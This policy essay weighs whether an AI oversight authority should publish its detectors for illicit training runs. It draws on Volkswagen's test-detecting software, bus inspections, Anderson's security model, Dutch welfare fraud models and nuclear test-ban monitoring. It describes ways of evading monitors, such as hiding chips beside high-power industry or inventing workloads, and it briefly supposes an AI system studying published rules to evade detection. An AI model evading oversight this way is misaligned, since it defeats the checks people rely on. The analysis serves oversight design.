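Suppose the police announce that they look for drug smugglers among people who pay cash for last-minute plane tickets. Smugglers could respond by booking two weeks ahead with a credit card. But cash leaves fewer records, and smugglers may not know two weeks ahead when they will travel, so the change could do them more harm than good. The fourth condition excludes people who respond to a rule by behaving better. A borrower who starts paying on time after learning that lenders dislike late payments has become a safer borrower. A company that registers its chips because it has read how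 the authority finds unregistered ones has complied with the rules.

Placing the chips beside the aluminium smelter meets all four conditions. Many businesses use a lot of electricity, the evader chooses the site, moving there is cheap compared with a large training run, and the run goes ahead as before.

Cofone and Strandburg think gaming is much rarer than officials suggest, and suspect some officials of exaggerating it to avoid scrutiny. But several of their reasons apply better to loan applicants and prisoners seeking parole than to a state. They think people are unlikely to falsify the data an algorithm uses, because few can break into the databases, but a government's hackers might be able to. They also argue that a formula with many inputs is hard to game, since a person would have to understand it and change many things together. But a state could hire engineers to search for the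 right combination. The evader may also be an AI system that can read everything the authority publishes and work out what to change.

They accept that law enforcement is a special case. A job applicant wants the employer's attention, but a drunk driver who knows where the police checkpoint is will take another road. Smugglers can also waste police time by sending out many innocent travellers who fit the profile. But avoidance doesn't work when the activity necessarily produces the data, as buying chips tracked from the factory would.

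Cofone and Strandburg recommend disclosing part of the method when gaming is a real danger. Banks tell customers which facts affect a credit decision without giving the exact weight of each. An AI authority could similarly publish that it looks at electricity, cooling water and purchases of network equipment, but not how it combines them. This would make evasion harder, because an evader who doesn't know which sign matters most has to hide all three. Decision-makers can also look for a stronger proxy, which improves their decisions and makes gaming harder.

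### How Volkswagen recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel fraud met all four conditions. Before selling a new model in the United States, a manufacturer must show the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the car meets pollution limits in standard laboratory tests. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a speed curve prescribed in published regulations. The main test lasts 1,874 seconds, or about half an hour, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018). The EPA repeats some of the tests, but manufacturers run them first, so the agency could hardly have kept the speed curve secret from them.

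Volkswagen wrote software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test. Daly and Krisher (2015), in *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*, reported that the engine's computer checked the speed, steering wheel position, air pressure and other factors. It turned on the full controls for smog-forming nitrogen oxides if these indicated a test, and turned them off on real roads. The fraud began with the 2009 models and grew to involve about 500,000 cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

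The researchers who exposed this hoped to show that diesels could be clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit that advises governments, wanted to use cars sold in the United States to persuade European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible, according to CAFEE (2019), the engine research centre at West Virginia University. The centre received about $69,387 for the project (slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

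*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three diesel cars, two rented and one obtained from a private owner. The researchers checked the cars for faults, fitted each with portable measuring equipment, and drove it along five routes in California: a motorway, three city routes, and a road that climbs about 1,000 metres into the hills near Los Angeles. They also drove one car about 4,000 kilometres, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Two of the cars went through the standard test in California's official laboratory as well. The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

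| Car | Standard laboratory test | Five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit in the hills |

The study did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today (2015), the university's news site, later identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens.

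Difficult driving can't explain the whole gap. One city route closely follows the Los Angeles streets that engineers used when developing the original laboratory test, and car A still emitted at least 15 times the limit there. The engines were also warm during the road tests, whereas the laboratory test includes a cold start, which usually raises emissions. But three cars are a small sample, and Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to those three. High emissions on the road can also have innocent causes, such as exhaust that is too cool for the emission controls to work well.

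Regulators therefore had evidence of a problem but not of its cause. They confronted Volkswagen in May 2014. The company recalled cars late that year, but the recall brought little improvement. Its engineers admitted the fraud on 3 September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels. By January 2017 the American civil and criminal penalties had reached $4.3 billion.

Keeping the speed curve secret would probably not have prevented the fraud. It would have removed one clue, but a car on rollers can still detect that nobody is turning the steering wheel. Volkswagen's cars only needed to recognise laboratory conditions, which the company could learn from its own tests. The agency's mistake was to rely on a test that a car could distinguish from ordinary driving. It had plenty of warning, having taken action against Volkswagen in 1974 for failing to disclose two devices that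 altered the emission controls on about 25,000 cars. In 1995 it had a similar case against General Motors that involved 470,000 Cadillacs as well as other cars.

### Two ways to repair the test

The American and European authorities both responded by testing cars on the road, but they disagreed about how much to tell the manufacturers.

A week after the scandal broke, EPA (2015) wrote to manufacturers that, in addition to the standard tests, it might test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably expect in normal use. The agency did not describe the additional tests, and Christopher Grundler, who ran its transportation office, told reporters that manufacturers "don't need to know," according to Good Morning America.

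This secrecy was limited. Manufacturers knew the emission limits and that extra tests were coming, and they could guess that some would take place on the road, but they couldn't program a car to recognise a particular test. The policy resembles the inspectors' practice of publishing the method but keeping the draw secret, although the agency also kept secret the list it drew from.

The agency's inspector general examined the results in 2018. By then the extra tests included variations on the standard speed curves, new curves, and measurements on the road. The inspector general found that the agency had used them effectively to detect violations by other manufacturers, and noted that some illegal devices result from poor design or a misunderstanding of how the engine and its controls interact rather than from fraud.

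The audit is good evidence that the extra tests found violations that the standard ones missed, but it doesn't show that secrecy helped. The agency introduced the new tests and the secrecy at the same time, and it might have caught the same cars with a published road test.

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had earlier found that diesel cars emitted, on average, four to seven times the permitted nitrogen oxides on certain road routes. A working group then considered two remedies. One was to keep the laboratory test but generate a random speed curve each time. Carmakers could not have known the curve in advance, but a car could still have detected from the rollers that it was being tested. The other remedy was to measure emissions on the road with portable equipment. ICCT (2014) reported that the group was preparing to add such a test to the approval process for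 new cars.

When a car is tested on a public road, traffic makes its speed unpredictable. Thompson and colleagues averaged 78 kilometres an hour on the motorway route outside rush hour and 42 in the evening rush hour. In central Los Angeles they averaged 24 on ordinary weekdays and 38 on a public holiday. No manufacturer can store the speed curve in a car's computer, because nobody knows it until the trip is over. From the published rules of a road test, manufacturers mostly learn which kinds of driving have to be clean. If they respond by making their cars clean in all of them, the fourth condition for gaming is not met.

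If the rules for such a test list the temperatures, slopes and speeds that count, a manufacturer can still turn down the controls outside that range. Car C would have passed any road test that left out steep hills. Car B stayed below the limit on flat stretches of the trip to Seattle while cruising at a steady 120 kilometres an hour, so it would have passed a test on level motorway too. A regulator can prevent manufacturers from exploiting the published range by making it very wide or adding a few unannounced tests beyond it.

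Grundler thought the European reform was far from enough. He told a committee of the European Parliament that regulators must also test cars already in use and have the power to act on the results (Fortune, 2016). His objection concerned enforcement more than publication, since a regulator with an excellent test would still fail if it could not punish anyone. Finding out whether secrecy itself made a difference would require comparing the road emissions of new cars on both continents before and after the reforms, and allowing for differences in limits and penalties.

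### Inspectors in and out of uniform

Bus inspections give a better measure of how evaders use information, though only one kind of information. *Visible or Covert* (Wallimann, Brütsch and Huber, 2026) studied 178,686 inspection records for 2025 from PostAuto, Switzerland's largest regional bus operator. Passengers board without showing a ticket, and inspectors make random checks, mostly in ordinary clothes but sometimes in uniform.

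In a simple comparison, plain-clothes inspectors found 0.61 fare evaders an hour and uniformed ones 0.41. But PostAuto used uniforms more often on lines through larger towns, where passengers may differ. To account for this, Wallimann and colleagues grouped the records by line, month and time of day, and added 71 characteristics of each line, such as the local population, the number of travelcard holders and the amount of recent inspection.

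They analysed these data with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that builds many decision trees. Each tree sorts inspections into groups in which a uniform seems to have a similar effect, then compares uniformed and plain-clothes inspections within each group. It uses separate parts of the data for sorting and comparing, to avoid counting a chance pattern as a real effect. On average across the trees, a uniform reduced the number of evaders found by 0.156 an hour (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.10 to 0.21), or about 26 per cent of the overall average.

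The method can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. If the more skilful inspectors preferred ordinary clothes, some of the effect would be due to their skill. Only about 7 per cent of the grouped observations involved uniforms, which also leaves fewer close comparisons. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and Wallimann and colleagues cite an earlier study from Münster, Germany, where inspectors caught more people without tickets after they stopped wearing uniforms in December 2016.

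A passenger who sees a uniform learns that this bus is about to be inspected, but nothing new about how inspections work. The study is therefore evidence for keeping secret which targets have been selected for inspection, but it offers little evidence on whether to publish the inspectors' manual.

It is also hard to tell from the number of evaders caught whether the uniform failed. Some passengers who see an inspector buy a ticket, which is what the operator wants, while others get off and ride free on the next bus. Both reduce the number caught. Wallimann and colleagues interpret the drop in detections as immediate deterrence, partly because inspectors checked about as many passengers an hour in uniform as without. But a uniform reduced detections by only about one every six hours, so the number of passengers checked would hardly have changed even if all those evaders had got off. The study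 also doesn't measure whether seeing a uniform makes people pay on later trips.

An AI authority could make the same mistake if it judged publication by the number of violations it detects. Suppose 20 companies each plan a forbidden training run, and a secret detector catches 30 per cent of them. The authority detects six runs, and 14 succeed. If it publishes the method, 12 companies might give up, while the other eight adapt and face only a 10 per cent chance of detection. The authority would then detect only about one run, but publication would have roughly halved the number that succeed, from 14 to about seven. With these odds, publication reduces the number of successful violations if at least five of the 20 companies abandon their runs altogether, rather than moving them elsewhere.

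PostAuto also sometimes sends enough inspectors to cover every exit, so that passengers can see them but can't escape. These inspections found 0.072 fewer evaders per hour of staff time than ordinary ones, probably because they require more people and more waiting. They may still catch a larger share of the evaders on board. For an authority, a method that works in full view may likewise take more staff time than one that relies on surprise.

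### When hiding the rule causes mistakes

Computer scientists study the gaming of classifiers under the name strategic classification. A classifier is a rule that uses data about people or things to sort them into groups, such as good and bad credit risks. In strategic classification, people change their data to get a better result, which takes some effort or money, and the designer tries to choose a rule that still works after they do.

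Hiding the detection rule can mislead honest people as well as cheats, because both respond to it. Suppose the authority asks each registered data centre for records that explain its electricity use. The 100 honest sites can usually explain 80 per cent of it, and the 10 cheating sites 70 per cent. Every site is willing to pay to explain up to 15 percentage points more. Honest sites do this by installing better meters, and cheats by inventing harmless workloads.

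If the authority ignores gaming, it might set the pass mark at 75 per cent, halfway between the two groups. If it expects gaming, it might choose 90. The table assumes that when the mark is secret, half the sites that need to add something don't add enough.

| Pass mark | If published | If secret |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | All 10 cheats pass | 5 of the 10 cheats pass |
| 90% | No mistakes | 50 honest sites fail |

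With a pass mark of 75, keeping the mark secret helps catch cheats, although a cautious cheat would add the full 15 points anyway and pass. With a mark of 90, secrecy produces 50 false accusations and catches no additional cheats. The honest sites need ten more points, which they can add if they know the mark. The cheats need 20 but can add only 15, so they fail whether or not they know it.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, cite two studies with similar conclusions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme et al., 2021) found that publishing a classifier can make it more accurate. The effect depends on the difference in error between a hidden classifier and a published one designed to withstand gaming. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang et al., 2022) found that transparency may improve a classifier's predictions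 even if people can easily game it.

Publication helps in the example only because honest sites can improve their records more easily than cheats can fake theirs. If cheats could add 25 points, they could reach 95 per cent, as high as any honest site, and no pass mark would separate the two groups. Even when publication works, every honest site has to pay for better meters.

The argument is weaker for the search for hidden data centres. Someone hiding chips in a warehouse would read a published rule carefully, but the owner of a cold-storage warehouse has probably never heard of the authority and won't rearrange the warehouse's electricity records to suit the rule.

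## Whether outside scrutiny finds faults the authority would miss or hide

Supporters of openness expect outside scrutiny to improve a published detector and to stop the authority from hiding errors or favouritism. A well-known mathematical argument counts against the first expectation, and two Dutch systems for detecting welfare fraud provide evidence about the second.

### Why openness might make no difference

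In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that under fairly standard assumptions, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally. He started from how long engineers take to find bugs. A bug that causes a failure every ten minutes turns up almost at once, while one that causes a failure every thousand hours takes about a thousand hours to find. Testers remove the obvious bugs first, and each later one takes longer. Engineers have long known that a large program needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it will run for 100,000 hours between failures.

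The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose a bug causes failures at a rate *E*. The chance that nobody has found it after *t* hours of random testing is e^(−*Et*).
2. In a large program with many different bugs, the failure rates of those that remain add up to about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with. Twice as much testing halves the failure rate.
3. Now suppose the maker hides the source code, so that every bug takes *λ* times as long to find. An attacker will find a flaw at the rate *K*/(*λt*), which is *λ* times slower than before.
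4. But if the friendly testers also had to work without the source code, their *t* hours achieved only as much as *t*/*λ* hours of open testing. With *t*/*λ* in place of *t*, the attacker's rate is *K*/*t* again, because *λ* cancels out.

Secrecy makes each bug harder to find, but it also leaves more of the easy ones for attackers. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of the paper, Anderson cites an estimate that *λ*, the factor by which secrecy makes bugs harder to find, is between 3 and 5 for mature software. He assumes that there are many independent bugs, that testers find them at random, and that the maker fixes each one immediately. He compares his result to a theorem in economics that every well-behaved kind of auction raises the same revenue under ideal conditions. In practice, small differences in the rules led to huge differences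 in revenue when governments auctioned mobile-phone licences. The theorem is still useful because auctioneers can use it to see which conditions to check, and Anderson wanted his own result to be useful for security in the same way.

One condition fails for an AI authority because its own staff would have the full design even if nobody else did. The fourth step therefore doesn't apply to them. Suppose the staff test a detector for 100,000 hours, *K* is 1 and *λ* is 4. If the design stays secret, an evader needs about 400,000 hours to find a flaw, which is a year's work for 200 engineers. If the authority publishes the design, the evader needs only as many hours as friendly testers have already spent. Outsiders would have to contribute 300,000 hours of testing, three times as much as the staff, to offset what the evader gained from publication.

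Anderson thinks such a head start hardly matters for commercial software, because tens of thousands of customers soon do far more testing than the company's staff. An AI authority would have far fewer outside testers. *λ* depends on where the detector is. If a state has taken apart a device in its own data centre, it already has the design, so *λ* is close to 1 and almost any outside testing is a gain. For analysis software on the authority's own computers, *λ* could be much larger than 4, and outsiders might never do enough testing to compensate.

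### Who looks, who reports and how fast faults get fixed

Anderson observes that evaluators paid by a product's maker often find far fewer flaws than competitors and ambitious students do later. When a satellite broadcaster encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany who couldn't legally subscribe worked hard to break the system. A published AI detector might attract similar efforts from universities and AI companies, especially if the authority offered prizes.

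Volunteers mostly study what interests or annoys them. Anderson doubts they will ever examine a dull component, such as the software that runs a smartcard reader, as closely as an enemy government might. The dull parts of an AI detector would include seals, connectors and the routine that restarts the device after a power cut. Studying hardware also takes chips and laboratory equipment that few volunteers have.

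Attackers have another advantage in a complicated system, because they need to find only one flaw. In Anderson's extreme example, a system has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will remove about 1,000 bugs, with about a one in a thousand chance of removing the one the attacker found. If a detector is simple enough to have only a handful of flaws, these odds no longer apply, and reviewers might find them all.

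Flaws can also be related, so that finding one leads to others. Banks protect the PINs of cash-machine customers with special processors whose design was fairly obscure for about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson considers the technology largely ineffective as a result. This counts against secrecy, since the weaknesses had been there all along, but it also suggests that publishing late is risky. If every AI chip contained the same monitoring circuit, one published attack could work on all of them.

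The people who find a flaw don't always report it. A data-centre operator has little reason to tell the authority that its device is easy to deceive, and a government might keep the discovery for its own use. According to Anderson, the US government prefers to hear about flaws in some products first, so that its agencies can exploit them for a while.

Even after someone reports a flaw, the maker may do nothing. Anderson's research group often found that companies kept quiet about flaws until something like television coverage forced them to act, sometimes because managers had promised their bosses that the product was secure. One company had nine months' notice before publication and spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. An authority that had assured governments its detector worked would be in a similar position. Outsiders who can publish flaws in the detector give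 the authority a reason to act, even if they are not better engineers than its staff.

How fast the maker can fix a flaw matters most for hardware. The security researcher Eric Rescorla, whose work Anderson discusses, suggested that disclosing and fixing flaws may do more harm than good even in software. If a program has a very large number of independent flaws, fixing one barely protects the users who install the correction, while everyone who hasn't installed it becomes an easy target. Other researchers disagree and argue for faster disclosure. But if the authority needed three years to replace a faulty chip, every site would spend those years in the position of a user who hasn't installed the correction.

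So the authority should invite attacks on a hardware design before manufacturing starts, early enough to allow a redesign. Timing matters less for analysis software, which the authority can correct in days. Publishing a flaw in chips already in use may still help because, as Hall and colleagues point out, other designers can learn what not to do. But that mainly benefits the next generation of chips, while evaders can exploit the flaw in the current one.

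Anderson had little data to test any of this. Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year at the time. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so it should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable if only testing effort mattered. He suggests that Linux, whose code is public, may have compensated through better code or more effective testing. But the number of reported flaws is a poor measure of reliability because it also depends on how hard people look.

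### A risk model that a court could not check

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It could combine 17 categories of personal data from different agencies. A risk model gave people points for suspicious signs, with more for rarer ones, and anyone above a set total became a potential hit. Government analysts then decided whether to file a risk report. A report could stay on a register for two years without the person's knowledge.

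Several civil-society groups sued. The government refused to disclose the risk model or the signs it used, because citizens could then adjust their behaviour. It told the court that the model was a simple decision tree, that its inspectorate had validated it, and that it didn't use self-learning software. But it gave the court nothing it could use to verify these claims.

The Hague District Court (2020) accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to intrude on private life and that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves. But it ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable."

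The court found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report if nobody could check how the model reached its result. People who weren't the subject of a report also couldn't tell whether the government had handled their data properly. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the model would treat poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. It did not find that this had happened, but it couldn't tell whether the safeguards prevented it. No independent body reviewed a whole project in advance. An advisory group looked at each request, but its advice was not binding and its members came from agencies that wanted to catch fraud.

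The court objected to the government keeping the model secret without "further legal safeguards to compensate". It did not require the government to publish everything, and it said the government had no obligation to give the model to the groups that had sued. So a secret model might be lawful if someone independent could check it. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups.

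An AI authority would handle much less personal data, so the ruling would not apply to it directly. But a company whose data centre keeps getting inspected would have the same difficulty as the subject of a risk report. The company could show that it has no forbidden chips, but it could not show that the authority was wrong to suspect it.

### Inside Rotterdam's model

Journalists learned much more about another Dutch system. From 2017 to 2021 the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model, which the consultancy Accenture had helped to build, scored each person using 315 facts, including age, language and caseworkers' opinions. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. Officials visited some of them at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes.

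Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked governments across Europe for such models. Only Rotterdam handed one over, after almost two years. The city refused to release the model's training data, but it accidentally included the data in the source code of charts it sent.

The journalists first compared the scores of different groups in this data. To find out what caused the differences, they made two copies of the data that differed in only one characteristic. For example, everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other. They ran both copies through the model and counted how many people in each scored above the cutoff for the top 10 per cent of the original data.

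The model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men when only gender differed, and people with poor Dutch 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch. Parents were heavily over-represented among the high scores, but having one child made little difference alone, so most of the gap came from other characteristics associated with being a parent. When the journalists changed several characteristics together, the model flagged migrant mothers more than five times as often as single Dutch men.

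They also found faults unrelated to unequal treatment. The city had itself evaluated the model and found it only 50 per cent better than picking people at random. Age affected the score most, and younger people scored higher, but the training data contained only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880. The city confirmed that nobody had used the test for unequal treatment included in its code.

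The journalists did not have the results of past investigations, so they could show that the model flagged some groups more often, but not that it was wrong about them more often. The data was also unrepresentative, because about half the people in it had broken a rule, compared with about 21 per cent in a random sample of recipients.

Secrecy seems to have protected little here. People can't change their age or native language to avoid an investigation, so knowing many of the facts that most influenced the model's results would not have helped anyone cheat. But the case is weaker evidence that only the public can find such faults. The city said its own tests had led to similar conclusions, and it had changed the model's inputs four times before giving up. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city paused the model in 2021 after government-backed outside auditors warned that some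 of the data could produce biased results. The journalists later received the model, measured the bias and told the public about it, but people with some official access had already found the main problem.

### Publishing the errors first

Cofone and Strandburg argue that officials who run a detector are poor judges of whether it should stay secret. They call this a principal-agent problem, because officials act on the public's behalf but have their own interests and know things the public doesn't. If officials disclose a badly designed system, they risk embarrassment, lawsuits and extra work, while the public gets most of the benefits. Officials are therefore likely to exaggerate the danger of gaming, though some of their warnings may be right.

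Officials also work harder to avoid the errors they get blamed for. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of PredPol, a crime-prediction program whose predictions were wrong more than 99 per cent of the time, by the figures they cite. They argue that police departments would complain if it missed a crime but not if it sent officers to the wrong place, and the people it wrongly flagged had no say. A global AI authority would have a similar incentive. A missed violation might permanently damage its reputation, while a pointless inspection mostly bothers the site's owner. This may be the right trade-off for a dangerous technology, but the authority shouldn't be the only one to judge whether it is.

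Their remedy is to disclose in stages. The operator first publishes how often the system wrongly accuses people and how often it wrongly clears them, both overall and for each important group. These error rates don't reveal how the system works. If the errors fall more heavily on one group, or are mostly of one kind, the operator has to justify this. If it can't, it has to disclose more, perhaps where the data came from, then parts of the code.

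Error rates can also help test an official's excuse that secrecy is needed to prevent gaming. Gaming does harm by letting guilty people pass as innocent. If an agency already lets many guilty people through and seems to accept this, it is odd for it to insist on secrecy to stop a few more. A system that rarely makes mistakes is usually hard to game, because it measures something closely tied to the conduct itself.

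Cofone and Strandburg accept secrecy for a detection method that works only until its targets learn about it, if officials can explain why they have no equally good method that is harder to game. For example, police might reliably identify gang members by watching a hideout that only the gang uses, but the gang would move if it found out. Similarly, an AI authority might reliably find hidden chips because smugglers all use one shipping agent. Even with a low error rate, that method would not be safe to publish, because smugglers could switch agents.

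Their claim that error rates are safe to publish also needs qualifying. If the authority announced that it detects 90 per cent of violations at large sites and 20 per cent at small ones, evaders would use small sites. The authority could publish its false alarms in detail, since those reveal less about where to hide, and give only an overall figure for missed violations.

### When there are almost no violations to count

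A welfare office investigates a thousand people a year and finds hundreds of irregularities, while a global AI authority might confirm four violations in a decade. If three were in one bloc of countries and one in another, the split would be almost no evidence for or against bias, because chance alone would produce one at least that uneven about 62 per cent of the time.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that even when nobody knows the error rates, an operator that can't produce them has failed a minimum standard, the distribution of decisions among groups is still visible, and a duty to publish forces operators to collect the missing information. Their first argument seems unfair to an AI authority, which would lack figures because violations are rare and hidden, not because it was careless.

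The second works much better, since there would be far more inspections than violations. Suppose two blocs each have 1,000 registered sites, and alarms lead to 60 fruitless inspections in one and 30 in the other. If both faced the same risk of a false alarm, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 800 times. The authority might have a good explanation, such as older electricity meters in the bloc with more fruitless inspections, but it would have to give one. Governments could make this comparison without knowing what sets off an alarm.

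Missed violations are harder to count. Rotterdam learned how common irregularities were by investigating some people at random. But if one data centre in a thousand is cheating, 100 thorough random inspections have less than a 10 per cent chance of including it. The authority would have to pay teams to stage violations as tests, which would be one way to collect the information that Cofone and Strandburg want. If it caught ten out of ten staged violations, it could be 95 per cent confident of catching at least 74 per cent of violations like them. To be equally confident of catching at least 99 per cent, it would need to catch about 300 in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of violation that the teams had thought of.

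### Showing the method to a few people

An authority could instead show everything to a small group of judges, auditors or engineers and publish only their conclusions. Cofone and Strandburg suggest this for the parts of a system that people could game, and compare it to the way magistrates review search warrants. The Hague court's reasoning is compatible with this approach. In Rotterdam, auditors identified the risk of bias before journalists had the model.

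Anderson's formula suggests that confidential review could be an efficient way to find flaws. In the earlier example, staff tested a detector for 100,000 hours, and secrecy made an evader take four times as long to find a flaw. If confidential reviewers add 50,000 hours, an evader needs about 600,000 hours to find one. If the authority published the design instead, outsiders would have to contribute 500,000 hours of testing to provide the same protection. This advantage disappears if the evader can get the design by taking a device apart.

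The calculation treats every hour of testing as equally useful, which overstates how much a small group would find. Anderson notes that a program can seem very reliable after long testing by one person, then show several new bugs as soon as someone else tries it. Reviewers chosen by the authority may also be less hostile than a rival state or a clever student. The experts who examined the Clipper chip's cipher in confidence judged it correctly, but it took an outsider to publish the flaw in the part that enforced monitoring. The authority could reduce this problem by letting several governments, including some that distrust it, appoint separate teams, though each added reviewer would increase the risk that the design leaks.

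A small group also can't replace the people under inspection. A data-centre engineer might see at once that an alarm came from a faulty cooling pump, but only if someone explains what set it off. The authority could give the owner that explanation after an inspection, without publishing the general rule.

Reviewers who must stay silent have little power over an authority that ignores them. SyRI's advisory group could only advise. Anderson thinks that without the threat of eventual disclosure, little may get done. Reviewers would be more effective if they could publish an unfixed flaw after a set period, as security researchers do. But while they waited for a faulty chip to be replaced, governments would be relying on a detector that the reviewers knew was flawed.

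## Whether states accept a detector they can examine, and whether it still catches them

A city can investigate its welfare recipients without their permission, but a global AI authority would need governments to let in its instruments and inspectors. The governments most able to cheat are also the most able to refuse. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades, and their experience offers some evidence on whether states are more willing to accept a detector they can examine, and whether such a detector can catch a state determined to hide something.

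### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect an underground explosion from far away but couldn't always distinguish it from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven, as Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative*. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They never reached a compromise, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

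The difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose seismographs left 100 tremors a year unexplained, and ten of them were secret tests. Three randomly chosen inspections would have a 27 per cent chance of including at least one test, and seven would have a 53 per cent chance. But no seismologist could tell either government which chance was good enough. Daley describes both three and seven as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

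More openness about the method would hardly have helped, because both sides understood seismographs. The obstacle was the visits, since any visit that reassured one side also gave it a chance to spy on the other.

### Whose secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this difficulty explains why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their argument, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses the state could exploit in a later crisis or war.

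Suppose an AI agreement is worth 10 to each of two states, and each will sign only if it has at least a 25 per cent chance of detecting a violation by the other. Cameras at the gates of data centres would detect 10 per cent of violations and reveal secrets worth 2. Inspectors inside the buildings would detect 60 per cent but reveal secrets worth 15. The states sign nothing, because the cameras detect too few violations and the inspectors reveal secrets worth more than the agreement. A device that detected 60 per cent of violations and revealed secrets worth 3 would make an agreement possible.

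The owner of an inspected data centre has secrets to protect, including the number and location of its chips, the design of its models, and how quickly it could train the next one. The inspecting authority has different secrets, such as its alarm settings and informants. If the authority publishes how a network tap works, it gives up one of its own secrets but none of the owner's. Publication makes the owner's secrets safer, because its engineers can check what the tap sends out.

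Nearly all states have agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Baker expects secrecy to be a manageable problem for AI agreements too, provided that engineers first develop secure ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them.

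Daley is less optimistic, because better AI analysis helps inspectors not only detect violations but also infer other things from the same records. Improving the detector can therefore make the inspected state less willing to accept it. Keeping old records for later checks carries this risk, because newer software might reveal something the data centre's owner never expected to disclose. To reduce the risk, the agreement could require the records to stay in the data centre and let the owner examine any new program before it runs on them.

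Daley points out another difficulty, which no inspection technology would solve. If a large enough lead in AI would last, the leading state has little reason to accept monitoring that warns its rival.

### A network with a published address list

The negotiators who finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 relied mainly on instruments that detect explosions from a distance. An annex to the treaty's protocol lists every monitoring station and its coordinates. When complete, the network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to *The International Monitoring System* by the CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that runs the network. In February 2026, 307 of the 337 facilities were certified and operating (CTBTO, 2026).

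The stations use four methods. Defense One's *North Korea Is Testing Not Just Bombs* (2017) explains what each is for, and the treaty gives the number of stations.

| Method | What it picks up | Stations planned |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Waves in the ground from underground tests | 170 |
| Infrasound | Very low sounds from tests in the atmosphere | 60 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound from tests under water | 11 |
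| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases from any test | 80 |

Every state that has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can get the data from its monitoring network. A government that distrusts the analysis by the treaty's organization, the CTBTO, can do its own, and one that isn't worried about secret tests can still use the data to help with tsunami warnings and earthquake monitoring.

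The treaty has been signed by 187 states and ratified by 178. It is not yet in force because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so. The nine include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty enters into force, nobody can demand an on-site inspection under it. Most states have accepted an open network that monitors from a distance, but the old dispute about on-site inspections has never had to be settled in practice.

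It is hard to say how much of this acceptance is due to openness. A seismic station reveals little about its host, and stations in neighbouring countries would still monitor a government that refused to take part. An AI authority's devices would sit inside data centres, where they could reveal much more. Openness also didn't win over the nine states. Some of them may want to keep the option of testing, and publishing the locations of seismographs wouldn't change that.

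### Six tests and two faint tremors

The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, between 2006 and 2017. After the first, when the network still lacked many stations, one in Yellowknife, Canada, found traces of radioactive gas 7,500 kilometres away, according to Scoop's *CTBTO Vs. System To Monitor Nuclear Test Ban*. The gas matters because seismic waves can show that something exploded but not that the explosion was nuclear. After the 2013 test, stations at Takasaki in Japan and Ussuriysk in Russia detected radioactive xenon, which confirmed that the test was nuclear. More than 100 stations detected the last and largest test, in September 2017 (CTBTO).

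This is good evidence that the instruments work, but weaker evidence that they can catch a state trying to hide a test, because North Korea announced its tests.

The CTBTO says its network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. It can estimate this threshold without waiting for violations, because earthquakes and mining blasts test the seismographs every day. An AI authority would have no natural supply of test cases like this.

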